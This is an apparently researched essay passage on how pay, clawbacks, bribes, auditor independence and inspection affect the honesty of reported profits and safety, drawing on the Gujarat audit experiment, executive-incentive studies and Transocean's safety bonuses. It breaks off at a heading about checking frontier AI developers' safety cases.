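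Clawbacks and deferred pay are harder to use for safety, because an unsafe system may never have an accident. Suppose an unsafe system has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and a safe one has a 0.1 per cent chance. After five years, 99.5 per cent of safe systems will have had no serious accident, but neither will 90.4 per cent of unsafe ones. To make a safe system worth $75,000 more to the manager than an unsafe one, the owner would have to promise a bonus of about $823,000 for five years without a serious accident, and about nine in ten managers with unsafe systems would collect it. If the annual chances were 0.1 per cent and 0.001 per cent instead, the bonus would have to be about $15 million.

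A clawback after an accident has the same weakness. With the more frequent accidents, a manager who obtains a certificate by inflating her report has about a 10 per cent chance of losing her bonus within five years, so the clawback removes only a tenth of her expected gain. For a bonus of $214,000, the firm would need to add a fine of about $2 million to remove the rest. With the rarer accidents, the fine would be about $43 million, which few managers could pay. An audit firm may be able to pay more, but it too is liable only if the false certificate is discovered. If only one false certificate in ten is discovered, the penalty has to be ten times as large to give the auditor the same incentive to check.

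Lauzier's sliding scale of pay avoids this problem, and so do internal controls that make a report harder to falsify, because both affect the manager before she reports. Neither requires anyone to learn the true result afterwards.

The owner or a regulator can also investigate without waiting for an accident. If investigators thoroughly re-examined a random tenth of certified systems and always identified the unsafe ones, a clawback would deter inflated reports about as much as one that relied on waiting five years for the more frequent accidents. The investigators would need better evidence than the auditor had, which can be expensive to gather. Nortel's new chief executive said that nearly half of the company's 1,500 finance employees had to help correct its accounts.

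## What keeps the auditor strict when the client is paying?

So far we have assumed that the auditor weighs his errors as the public would want. But in most markets, the company he audits chooses and pays him, and it can hire another auditor if he refuses to certify its report.

Suppose the auditor still minds a false certification four times as much as a false refusal, but every refusal, right or wrong, now also costs him φ in lost business. (φ is in units of one false refusal.) Certifying a report costs him 4 times the chance that it is inflated. Refusing it costs him the chance that it is accurate, plus φ. He therefore certifies when the odds that the report is accurate are better than

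(4 − φ) / (1 + φ)

With no business at stake, the auditor needs odds of 4 to 1 to certify, as before. When φ is 1.5, he needs only even odds, as if the two errors were equally bad. When φ is 4 or more, he certifies everything.

If the rate of inflation b stays at 0.6, as in one row of the earlier threshold table, cutting the ratio from 4 to 1 lowers the auditor's threshold from 1.44 to 0.74. He then certifies 22.8 per cent of inflated reports instead of 7.5 per cent, and refuses 10.5 per cent of accurate ones instead of 28.7 per cent. Among 1,000 systems, false certifications rise from 23 to 68, and false refusals fall from 143 to 52.

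Managers with safe systems also gain from this leniency, so an honest client may prefer an auditor who is afraid of losing her. But b would not stay at 0.6, because at the $1.59 million bonus that produced that value, a 22.8 per cent chance of passing is enough to make every manager with an unsafe system inflate her report. The auditor would respond by raising his threshold to 1, and would certify 79 unsafe systems.

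### Side deals and bribes

Besides repeat business, a client's manager can offer the auditor a side agreement. Singh compares an auditor who has such an agreement with one who is independent of the manager. The auditor with the agreement is more likely to certify profits he knows to be wrong, but he also gets better access to what the manager knows. Singh concludes that side agreements could make profit reports better or worse overall.

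Suppose that in the running case the manager's cooperation halves the standard deviation of the auditor's scores. With b at 0.6, an auditor who weighs the two errors equally then mistakenly certifies only 3.1 per cent of inflated reports, fewer than the stricter auditor with poorer evidence, and refuses only 1.7 per cent of accurate ones. But if he knowingly certifies even one in twenty of the inflated reports he recognises, he certifies more inflated reports in total than the stricter auditor does.

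Singh also finds that collusion makes profit reports more optimistic as the manager's incentive pay rises. This makes sense if the manager pays for the auditor's help out of what the certificate earns her. Better access is therefore more likely to be worth the loss of independence when her pay depends only weakly on the reported level.

Pagano and Immordino (2008), in *Corporate Fraud, Governance and Auditing*, model the bribe explicitly and ask when an auditor is worth hiring. Their result concerns the value of a company, not safety. The manager knows whether a further investment will pay off. She can divert an amount D to herself without legal penalty, but only if the company goes ahead rather than closing down, so she is tempted to report a bad project as a good one. D is large where outside governance (the laws and enforcement that restrain managers) is weak. She also owns a share γ of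 the company and bears that share of the loss.

For example, suppose the investment costs $10 million, a bad project returns only $5.5 million, and the manager owns 10 per cent of the company. Going ahead with a bad project costs her a tenth of $4.5 million plus a tenth of whatever she diverts. She gains by lying if D is more than $500,000. If an auditor discovers the truth, she can still bribe him, but he will not accept less than B, which reflects his conscience, his reputation and the legal penalties he risks. If B is $900,000, a bribe is worthwhile for her when D is more than $1.5 million. In general, the two limits are

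D₀ = γ/(1 − γ) × (loss on a bad project)

D₁ = D₀ + B/(1 − γ)

The owners hire an auditor only when D is between D₀ and D₁, where outside governance is of middling quality. Below D₀ the manager tells the truth, so they don't need an audit. Above D₁ she would bribe the auditor, so they skip the audit and let every project go ahead. Between the two limits, they pay for a better audit as D rises, because a mistaken investment costs them more. If half of all projects are bad and finding a bad one with probability g costs the auditor $5 million × g²/2, the best g rises from 0.5 at D₀ to 0.6 at D₁, then drops to zero just above D₁.

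In the running case, D is the bonus, which the manager gets only if the auditor certifies her report. If he detects that the report is inflated, she would pay him anything up to the whole bonus to certify it. An auditor who would take no less than $900,000 is safe from a manager with a bonus of $214,000, but not from one with a bonus of $1.59 million. Once the manager can bribe him, his threshold makes no difference. A larger bonus could therefore make a good audit more valuable up to a point and worthless beyond it. Real auditors differ in how large a bribe they would accept, and most may refuse any bribe, so audits would lose their value more gradually than in the model.

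The form of the manager's pay also matters. With D at $1.5 million, the owners would have to give her 25 per cent of the company to make her report honestly without an auditor. With an auditor, they only need to stop her from bribing him, and 10 per cent is enough. Heavier penalties on corrupt auditors raise B, which reduces the share she needs further, to zero if B exceeds D.

Shares work because she has to keep them until everyone knows how the project turned out. Options that she can exercise earlier have the opposite effect. Suppose she also holds options worth $400,000 if investors believe that the project is good. A false report now earns her that $400,000 too, and bribery becomes worthwhile when D is about $1.06 million instead of $1.5 million. Options that she can exercise only after the truth is known have no effect, because they are worthless after a bad project and she neither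 gains nor loses on them by lying.

Pagano and Immordino's best contract pays the manager D for admitting that a project is bad, and nothing otherwise. This removes her reason to lie, but it works only because she can't affect whether the project is good, which is not true of the manager in the running case. Long-held shares are a more practical model for safety if an accident would hurt the company's value.

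### Who hires the certifier

Someone other than the client can pay the auditor. In *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2013) describe two kinds of certifier that were first funded by the users of their findings and later by the companies they assessed. Insurance companies originally supported Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests the safety of electrical products, and used its findings to design and price their policies. In 1935 the organisation broke away from the insurers and began to charge manufacturers. Credit rating agencies first sold their analyses to investors, then in the 1970s switched to charging the companies whose debt they rated.

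The change did little damage at Underwriters Laboratories. Xu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers never gained much power over it, and that its near-monopoly, culture or enlightened self-interest may have protected it. They argue that the rating agencies' new arrangement might also have been harmless if the balance of power had not shifted toward issuers in the 1990s. Debt issuers created new kinds of assets that agencies were likely to rate differently, so it became worth shopping around for a good rating. The agencies published their criteria, so issuers could design assets to meet them. Issuers also gave the agencies consulting work and hired away individual raters at much higher salaries.

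Xu and colleagues' own model has two competing auditors, one more accurate and more expensive than the other. When auditors can choose what to report, competition pushes the more accurate one to behave more like the weaker one. The model also contradicts the earlier argument for penalising auditors. Companies must have an audit whatever it costs, so competing auditors add the expected fines to their fees, and Xu and colleagues find that only penalties on managers make certification more accurate. But the model holds the audits' error rates fixed, so penalties can't make auditors look harder, which is how liability worked in the models that favoured it.

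### An experiment with independent auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when clients lose their influence over auditors. It studies pollution, which is closer to safety than profit is.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, when doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently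 not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that appeared eligible in two industrial regions, and ran through 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid him a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of his readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after his own.
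- In the second year they also paid for accuracy, as measured by these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that particulates from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93 per cent of these plants, and just below it (75 to 100 per cent of the limit) at 73 per cent. In the repeated readings, 59 per cent of the plants were over the limit and only 19 per cent were just below it.

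The table compares auditors' readings with the back-checks for all pollutants.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings reported within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Excess of readings reported just below the limit | 27 points | 9 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. On average the auditors still understated pollution slightly, so they do not seem to have become too strict. Their greater honesty probably caused few false refusals of clean plants.

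Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at the reformed plants than at plants that had hired them directly. So the result cannot be due to differences between the firms that joined the scheme and those that did not.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to their clients. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency, as long as plants could choose whom to hire.

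About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The difference was mostly in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

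The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but seldom did either when a plant was slightly over. Honest audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures tentative. Gujarat later adopted part of it. According to 3ie, an organisation that funded the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and cited the findings in a revised scheme of January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require the random assignment of auditors. (J-PAL is a research network to which the four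 researchers belong.)

### Who checks the checker?

The researchers in Gujarat fixed and announced the rate of back-checks in advance. An inspector could instead wait for the audits and then inspect any that seem suspicious. *Audit the Auditors* compares the two approaches for financial audits. Inspection fixed in advance represents the PCAOB, and inspection by judgement represents the older American system in which audit firms reviewed one another.

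In the model, half of all projects are bad, and investors lose money if one goes ahead. The auditor always certifies a good project, and catches a bad one with probability g. If he certifies a bad one, an inspector exposes it with probability f and the auditor pays a penalty. The costs of auditing and inspection rise with the square of g and f, as in the earlier models. The auditor's best effort is

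g = lf/2

where l is his penalty divided by k, the amount that measures how costly it is for him to look. He works harder when he expects more inspection.

An inspector who relies on judgement gets a private hint about each certified project and then chooses

f = i × (the chance that the project is bad, given the certificate and the hint)

where i is the investors' loss divided by the corresponding measure of the inspector's costs. An inspector who fixes f in advance has no hint, but can take into account how the auditor will respond. Her best choice solves

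3lf² − (8 + 4il)f + 2i(l + 2) = 0

As an invented example, let i and l both be 0.8. The table gives f for bad projects that the auditor has certified.

| | Inspection f | Audit effort g | Undetected failures per 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, with a worthless hint | 0.37 | 0.15 | 269 |
| Fixed in advance | 0.48 | 0.19 | 212 |
| Judgement, with a perfect hint | 0.80 | 0.32 | 68 |

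If the hint is worthless, a fixed inspection rate is better than leaving the decision to the inspector's judgement. Most certified projects are good, so an inspector who decides afterwards sees little reason to inspect, and the auditor knows this. Committing to a rate of 0.48 makes him work harder, although once he has done the work she would rather cut it to 0.36. If the hint is perfect, she can concentrate on the bad projects and needs no commitment to make the auditor work hard. The main result is that investors prefer judgement if and only if the hint is informative enough.

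How much the inspector must know for judgement to be better than fixed inspection depends on whether the aim is to serve investors or to catch failures. Suppose she sometimes learns the truth about a project and otherwise learns nothing. In the example, investors prefer judgement if she learns the truth more than about 5 per cent of the time, but fixed inspection leaves fewer failures undetected until that figure reaches about 27 per cent. Between the two figures, investors prefer judgement only because it saves on inspections. For safety, where people other than investors suffer from a failure, the higher figure looks like the better guide.

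Heavier penalties on auditors and higher inspection costs both strengthen the case for fixed inspection. Doubling the auditor's penalty from l = 0.4 to l = 0.8 raises the best fixed inspection rate from 0.44 to 0.48. By contrast, an inspector who has a worthless hint and decides afterwards inspects slightly less when the penalty rises.

Real inspectors combine judgement with some commitment, but the model allows only one or the other. Its firm always submits a favourable report, so the manager's pay has no effect on whether the report is inflated. The auditor reports whatever he finds and never refuses a good project. The model therefore concerns how hard he looks, and cannot show whether inspection would make him too strict or stop him from taking a bribe.

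It also leaves out the risk that auditors who review one another will be lenient. Gujarat reduced that risk by using colleges that never audited the same class of plants. Their visits may have had a wider effect, since audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants outside the scheme. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

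## What happened where pay followed reported profit or reported safety?

The researchers in Gujarat changed the auditors' pay but not the plant managers'. Most of the evidence on managers' pay comes from the accounts of American companies. These companies publish both their profits and their top executives' pay, and it sometimes emerges years later that the profits were false, but much less is recorded about safety.

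### Do executives with more at stake inflate profits more?

Top executives at large American companies hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares and in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If inflating profits raises the share price, executives whose wealth rises faster with that price should inflate profits more. Researchers tested this repeatedly in the 2000s. Some found more questionable accounting where executives had more to gain from a higher share price. Others compared each offending company with a similar innocent one and found no difference in how much the executives stood to gain.

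Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, argued that most of this work had left out risk. Earlier researchers had usually measured price sensitivity, the amount an executive's holdings gain when the share price rises by 1 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues added risk sensitivity, the amount the holdings gain when the volatility of the company's share returns rises by one percentage point. (The finance literature calls the two measures delta and vega.)

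Risk matters because misreporting is a gamble. Armstrong and colleagues cite an estimate that companies lose 38 per cent of their market value on average when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, takes action against them. Suppose a company's share price stays at $50 if the manager reports honestly. Inflating profits would raise it to $60, but the manager has a one-in-three chance of being exposed. Exposure would leave the price at $31, which is 38 per cent below $50.

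A manager who owns 100,000 shares would gain $1 million if the inflation succeeds and lose $1.9 million if it fails. Her average gain is about $33,000, which is too little to tempt most people who dislike risk. A manager who holds 100,000 options to buy at $50 also gains $1 million if the inflation succeeds. If it fails, she lets the options lapse and is no worse off than if she had been honest. Her average gain is $667,000, before any fine or dismissal.

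The pay of the manager with shares is more sensitive to the share price, but the manager with options has the stronger reason to misreport. In the terms of the running case, options keep the reward s and remove part of the cost v, because a collapse in the share price no longer hurts her. The bonus in the running case works in much the same way, since a manager still gets her full salary if the auditor refuses her report.

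Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on data from 2,446 companies between 1992 and 2009 (20,445 company-years). They used three signs of misreporting: accounting adjustments that a company's circumstances do not explain, corrections of past accounts linked to fraud or misrepresentation, and SEC enforcement. The table shows how much each sign rises from the lowest tenth of companies by risk sensitivity to the highest, after allowing for price sensitivity, cash pay and the company's characteristics.

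| Sign of misreporting | Average | Rise from lowest to highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained adjustments, as a share of total assets | 12.2% | 4.9 points |
| Accounts later corrected, with a link to fraud or misrepresentation | 3% of company-years | 3 points |
| SEC enforcement | 2% of company-years | 2 points |

The rise was only 1.7 or 1.8 points with two other methods of estimating the unexplained adjustments. Price sensitivity usually predicted misreporting when Armstrong and colleagues considered it alone, but in nearly every test it no longer did once they included risk sensitivity. Executives with high price sensitivity seem to have misreported more mainly because they also tended to have high risk sensitivity.

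The pattern also appeared within companies over time, so it does not come only from lasting differences between companies. Armstrong and colleagues also paired companies that were alike in most of 18 characteristics but differed in risk sensitivity. About 3 per cent of the companies with higher risk sensitivity later corrected their accounts because of fraud or misrepresentation, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The figures for SEC enforcement were 2 and 1 per cent.

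The incentives of the five highest-paid executives as a group predicted misreporting, and the chief executive's own incentives did not improve the prediction. The terms on which the company granted the options mattered more than later changes in the share price. This makes it less likely that the options became risk-sensitive only because the company was already in trouble.

None of the three signs measures inflation directly. The unexplained adjustments may be honest, and Armstrong and colleagues count large downward adjustments as well as upward ones. The other two signs cover only what somebody discovered. All of these companies had to have their accounts audited, so the corrected accounts come closer to measuring false certifications than the inflation rate b, and they leave out inflated profits that an auditor stopped before publication. Boards also choose executives' pay, and a board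 that grants many options may differ from other boards in ways the data do not record.

### The people around the manager

An auditor who knows the client's industry well may keep pay incentives from leading to misreporting. Jayaraman and Milbourn (2015), in *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting*, found that chief executives with stronger equity incentives misreported more, but only where the auditor had little expertise in the client's industry.

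Jayaraman and Milbourn also found that companies with expert auditors gave their chief executives 14 per cent more equity incentives. The models would predict this, since an owner can safely offer stronger incentives when inflated reports are less likely to pass. A simple comparison of high-paying and low-paying companies will understate the danger of high pay, because the high-paying ones tend to have better auditors. To check that the auditors made the difference, Jayaraman and Milbourn studied the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors, and obtained similar results. However, they measured expertise, and an expert may find more of the truth without demanding stronger evidence before certifying.

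A senior executive usually needs help from the company's accountants to alter its figures. *How Accounting Employees' Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, describes a study of accountants at 384 US public companies between 2000 and 2004. Companies that paid their accountants more produced better financial reports. There was also some evidence that reports were worse where more of the accountants' pay depended on results, through profit bonuses or shares.

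Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. An accountant on a fixed salary has little to gain from joining a fraud and something to lose, while one with a profit bonus shares in the proceeds. Armstrong told Murray (2023), in *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?*, that higher pay for accountants reduces misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. He also warned that senior executives who control their accountants' pay could use it to encourage complicity.

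The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the researchers a second test, because it forced companies with poor accounting to improve. Those companies hired more accountants and raised their salaries, and the companies that gave the largest raises improved their reports the most. But a company under pressure from a new law is likely to change much more than salaries, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

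Safety departments have a similar structure. The engineers who record incidents are among the people most likely to stop a plant manager from inflating the reported safety level, but they have less reason to do so if they share in a bonus for a low incident count. These findings suggest paying the engineers a good fixed salary, although nobody in the study worked on safety.

### Do auditors charge more when executives have more to gain?

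American auditors have to consider executives' pay. A 2002 professional standard listed pay that depends heavily on aggressive targets as a risk factor for fraud. In June 2014, the PCAOB's *Release No. 2014-002* strengthened auditors' duties in areas with a history of misstatements, including a company's financial dealings with its executives.

Under the resulting text of the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, an auditor must read executives' employment and pay contracts and the company's filings about its dealings with them. The auditor should also consider questioning the chair of the board committee that sets executive pay, and looking at bonus arrangements for other senior managers. According to a note in the standard, measures used for incentive pay can create pressure to manipulate the accounts. These steps are meant to identify risks so that the auditor can design further procedures. The standard's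 approach is therefore close to the response in the models, but it does not specify how much harder the auditor should look.

Kim, Li and Li (2015), in *CEO Equity Incentives and Audit Fees*, examined audit fees from 2000 to 2009, using 11,726 company-years from non-financial companies in the S&P 1500. They used the same two measures as Armstrong and colleagues. Fees rose with the chief executive's risk sensitivity and did not depend on price sensitivity. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of risk sensitivity raised the fee by 3.9 per cent, or about $140,000 on the average 2006 fee of $3.6 million.

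Kim and colleagues also compared 357 cases where a company gave its chief executive options for the first time in three years with 1,337 cases where it gave none in that period. Fees rose 7.5 per cent more in the first group.

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis within companies and with additional measures of business risk, because risky companies might both grant more options and cost more to audit, and the result held. They also checked whether auditors were charging for the extra work of auditing option accounts. If so, fees should have risen with options granted to ordinary employees, who can do little to manipulate profits, but fees did not rise with those options. The chief financial officer's incentives made no difference once the analysis included the chief executive's.

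*Executive Equity Risk-Taking Incentives and Audit Pricing* (2015) also reports a strong link between risk sensitivity and fees from 2000 to 2010. The link was weaker after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and stronger where the chief executive was older or also chaired the board. In *How do auditors perceive CEO's risk-taking incentives?*, Fargher, Jiang and colleagues (2014) agree about risk sensitivity, but found that fees fell as price sensitivity rose. They reason that an executive with a large stake in the share price takes fewer risks. *Executive tournament incentives and audit fees* reports higher fees where promotion would bring executives a larger rise in pay.

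### Extra work or a risk premium?

A higher fee can mean that the auditor works more hours, charges more per hour, or both. If an audit takes 5,000 hours at $200 an hour, a 3.9 per cent increase could pay for 195 more hours or raise the hourly rate to $207.80. Only the extra hours would make the auditor more likely to find an inflated profit. The higher rate might compensate him for the risk of a lawsuit or pay for more experienced staff. Kim and colleagues had data on fees but not on hours, so their study shows that auditors notice executives' incentives, but not whether they audit more thoroughly as a result.

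In theory, audit fees can be a poor measure of effort. When the bonus doubled in the earlier example based on Ewert and Wagenhofer's model, only about an eighth of the rise in the audit fee paid for more work. The rest covered the penalties the auditor expected to pay for inflated reports he missed.

Researchers can separate the two explanations when they have data on audit hours, which South Korean companies must publish. *Increasing Audit Effort through the Public Disclosure of Audit Hours* explains that a higher fee per hour indicates a premium, while more hours at the same rate indicate effort. *Audit pricing of hard-to-read annual reports* describes a similar test. Auditors spent more hours on companies with such reports and charged them higher fees, but their hourly rates were no higher, so they were responding with effort. Comparing fees and hours in the same way for executives' pay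 would settle much of what Kim and colleagues leave open.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Bedard and Johnstone, who used one audit firm's own assessments of its clients. Where the partners saw a risk of manipulated profits, the firm planned more work and also charged higher rates. Auditors probably respond to executives' pay in both ways too.

The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues overlap in period and draw on the same database of executive pay. Together they show that auditors charged more where executives had high risk sensitivity, and that false accounts were nevertheless more common at those companies. This fits the prediction that the auditor offsets only part of the extra inflation, but it would also fit if auditors charged a premium and did no extra work. Neither study measures how much evidence an auditor demanded before certifying, so they do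 not show whether higher pay makes him stricter or how many accurate reports he refuses as a result.

### When readers know the pay contract

Investors, like auditors, can use information about managers' pay. In 2006 the SEC required companies to disclose much more about executives' pay, including the performance targets behind their bonuses. In *Uncertainty in Managers’ Reporting Objectives and Investors’ Response to Earnings Reports*, Ferri, Zheng and Zou tested whether the new disclosures made investors trust reported profits more.

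The rules applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2006. Companies whose year ended in December therefore had to comply almost a year before those whose year ended in September, October or November. Ferri and colleagues compared how far share prices in the two groups moved over that gap for a given surprise in reported profit. This response rose by about 20 per cent among the companies that had to disclose first, relative to the others. The groups did not differ in this way a year earlier.

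The increase came from profitable companies and was concentrated where disclosure had probably improved most, such as companies that revealed their chief financial officer's pay for the first time. This supports the theoretical claim that readers can allow for inflation if they know what the manager gains by it, but it does not show that managers inflated less. Publishing the terms of safety bonuses would also be cheap, but it would work only if regulators then corrected the reported level.

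### What makes managers hold back

Chen, Kelly and Salterio (2012), in *Do changes in audit actions and attitudes consistent with increased auditor scepticism*, ran an experiment with 171 experienced managers that changed the audit while keeping everything else the same. According to Smith School of Business' *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest*, each of them imagined running a division that was about to have a less rigorous audit than the year before. They then heard from managers of other divisions what the auditors were doing there, and could manipulate their own division's profit in a highly questionable way.

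In one version, the other divisions' audits were the same as last year. In others, the auditors tested more projects, sought a different kind of evidence by checking managers' claims with outsiders, or were more sceptical towards managers. The different kind of evidence reduced manipulation, even when it was unlikely to catch more of it. Neither testing more projects nor being more sceptical helped alone, but the two together did.

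Of the changes in the experiment, the sceptical attitude is closest to strictness. It did not deter the managers by itself, but this does not contradict the earlier models, because the managers knew only that auditors elsewhere had become more suspicious and that their own audit would be lighter. They seem to have worried about an audit they could not predict. In a safety audit, that would be a reason to vary the kinds of test from year to year instead of running more of the same ones. However, the managers were describing what they expected in an imagined company, and the experiment varied the audit, not their pay, so it cannot show whether a larger bonus would have overcome their caution.

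### What managers do when lying gets harder

Managers who are afraid to misreport can still legally distort investment, for instance by cutting research or advertising. *Information versus Investment* (Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, 2022) estimates the size of this effect by fitting a model to data on US public companies. In the model, managers choose between misreporting and distorting investment, and regulators choose how strongly to discourage misreporting.

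The data ran from 1999 to 2015, according to Chicago Booth. When companies overstated their profits, they also cut investment by about 2 per cent, so managers were using both methods at once. In the model, stricter rules against misreporting help at first, because reported profits become more informative and companies can raise money more cheaply. Past a certain point, the extra cuts to investment do more harm than the misreporting they replace. Terry and colleagues estimate that American rules have not yet reached that point, so tightening them somewhat would help.

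If regulators eliminated misreporting completely, however, the average company would lose 5.7 per cent of its value. If managers instead had no motive to manipulate either profits or investment, company value would rise by 2.4 per cent. The comparison favours changing the pay contract over blocking one way of exploiting it. Both figures are for situations far from anything in the data, and they depend on the model correctly predicting how managers would behave there. The more modest conclusion that some tightening would still be worthwhile depends less on the model being right.

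A manager who cuts spending to reach a profit target may cut the safety budget. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared American companies' injury records with their profits. Injury rates were higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending seem to account for the difference. A strict audit of the profit figures would not have prevented this, because the figures could be accurate.

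### Do strict auditors lose business?

Whether auditors stay strict depends partly on what it costs them. Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe studied American audit firms that issued adverse opinions on clients' internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts reliable. Colorado State University's summary, *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, reports that firms that issued more of these opinions had a client growth rate 2.8 per cent lower and collected 4.2 per cent less in audit fees.

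The loss was greater when the criticised client was prominent. Firms with a reputation for strictness recovered some of their growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions. This suggests potential clients were reacting to the reputation itself, and Cowle concludes that many companies prefer an easier audit. Another possible explanation is that firms that issue many adverse opinions may have had weaker clients to begin with.

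Cowle and Rowe's figures suggest that φ, the business an auditor loses with each refusal, is above zero for American auditors, even though an independent committee of the client's board has to choose the auditor. The penalty looks modest for an average audit firm. Only about 5 per cent of companies change auditor in a given year, so much of the lost business probably comes from clients the firm never wins. The figures don't show whether the penalty increases with executives' pay, as it would have to for a larger bonus to make the auditor more lenient.

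### Bonuses for low injury rates

The most common measure of workplace safety in American pay schemes is the number of injuries a company records. It is easy to count, but injured workers and their supervisors both help decide whether an injury is recorded. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined these schemes in its 2012 report *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is the federal regulator of workplace safety.

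GAO distinguished schemes that reward low injury rates from schemes that reward safe behaviour, such as reporting hazards. It estimated from a survey that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded low rates and 14 per cent rewarded safe behaviour. Experts told GAO that rewarding low rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries. If a whole team would lose its prize when one member reports a sprained wrist, the others have a reason to pressure him not to report it.

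There was little research on this concern. GAO identified six studies of incentive schemes. Two of them looked at injury reporting, and neither found that the schemes affected it. These results are weak evidence that the schemes are harmless, because unreported injuries are hard for researchers to find too.

One way to detect underreporting is to compare the official record with a source that workers have more reason to use. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with their workers' medical claims. Contractors with a poor safety climate, where workers thought management gave safety a low priority, had left 81 per cent of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 per cent for contractors with a good safety climate.

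At those rates, one contractor could have almost three times as many injuries as another with an identical log. Under-reporting also tends to be highest where conditions are worst, so a client could not correct for it by applying an average rate. The study did not examine bonuses, so it shows how unreliable the measure can be, but not that pay was the cause.

Audits of injury records have been rare. In a 2009 report, GAO found that OSHA checked the records of about 250 workplaces a year, out of some 130,000 large ones in high-hazard industries. At that rate, a workplace could expect one check about every 500 years. Inspectors did not routinely interview workers, who were most likely to know about a missing injury. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed said that company officials or workers had asked them to undertreat an injury so that it would not have to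 be recorded. In terms of Ewert and Wagenhofer's model, enforcement f was close to zero, and most companies had no outside auditor for these figures.

Executive bonuses for safety and sustainability have since become much more common. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) studied executive pay at public companies around the world. The share of companies that tied pay partly to environmental, social or governance measures rose from 1 per cent in 2011 to 38 per cent in 2021. Companies that did so also tended to improve on important environmental and social measures. But many of those measures come from the companies' own reports, so some of the improvement could come from inflated reporting.

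None of these studies measured a manager's pay, an auditor's strictness and the true level of safety together. Armstrong and colleagues had data on pay and on some of the profits that proved false, but not on how strict the auditors were. The Gujarat experiment measured the auditors' honesty and the true pollution, but not the effect of managers' pay. The prediction that higher safety bonuses would make auditors stricter, and so offset part of the inflation in reported safety, is therefore based on theory and on evidence about profit.

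### Transocean's best year

An accurate report can also mislead. Transocean owned and operated the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. Safety counted for a quarter of the formula for executives' annual bonuses, and the company measured it by the rate and potential severity of recordable incidents. In its 2011 statement to shareholders, Transocean described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history" by these measures. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

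Nobody had to falsify anything for this to happen. American companies usually express the incident rate per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Suppose a company has 20,000 employees who each work 2,000 hours, and it records 160 injuries. Its rate is 0.80. An explosion that kills eleven employees raises the rate to about 0.86. If the company also has 20 fewer minor injuries elsewhere, its rate for the year falls below 0.80.

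Even an auditor who demanded strong evidence for every entry in such a record would have been right to certify it. The rate mostly counts slips, cuts and falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. To catch the problem, he would have needed authority to ask whether the bonus was based on the hazard that mattered, as well as whether the company had counted correctly.

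## Who checks the safety cases of frontier AI developers?

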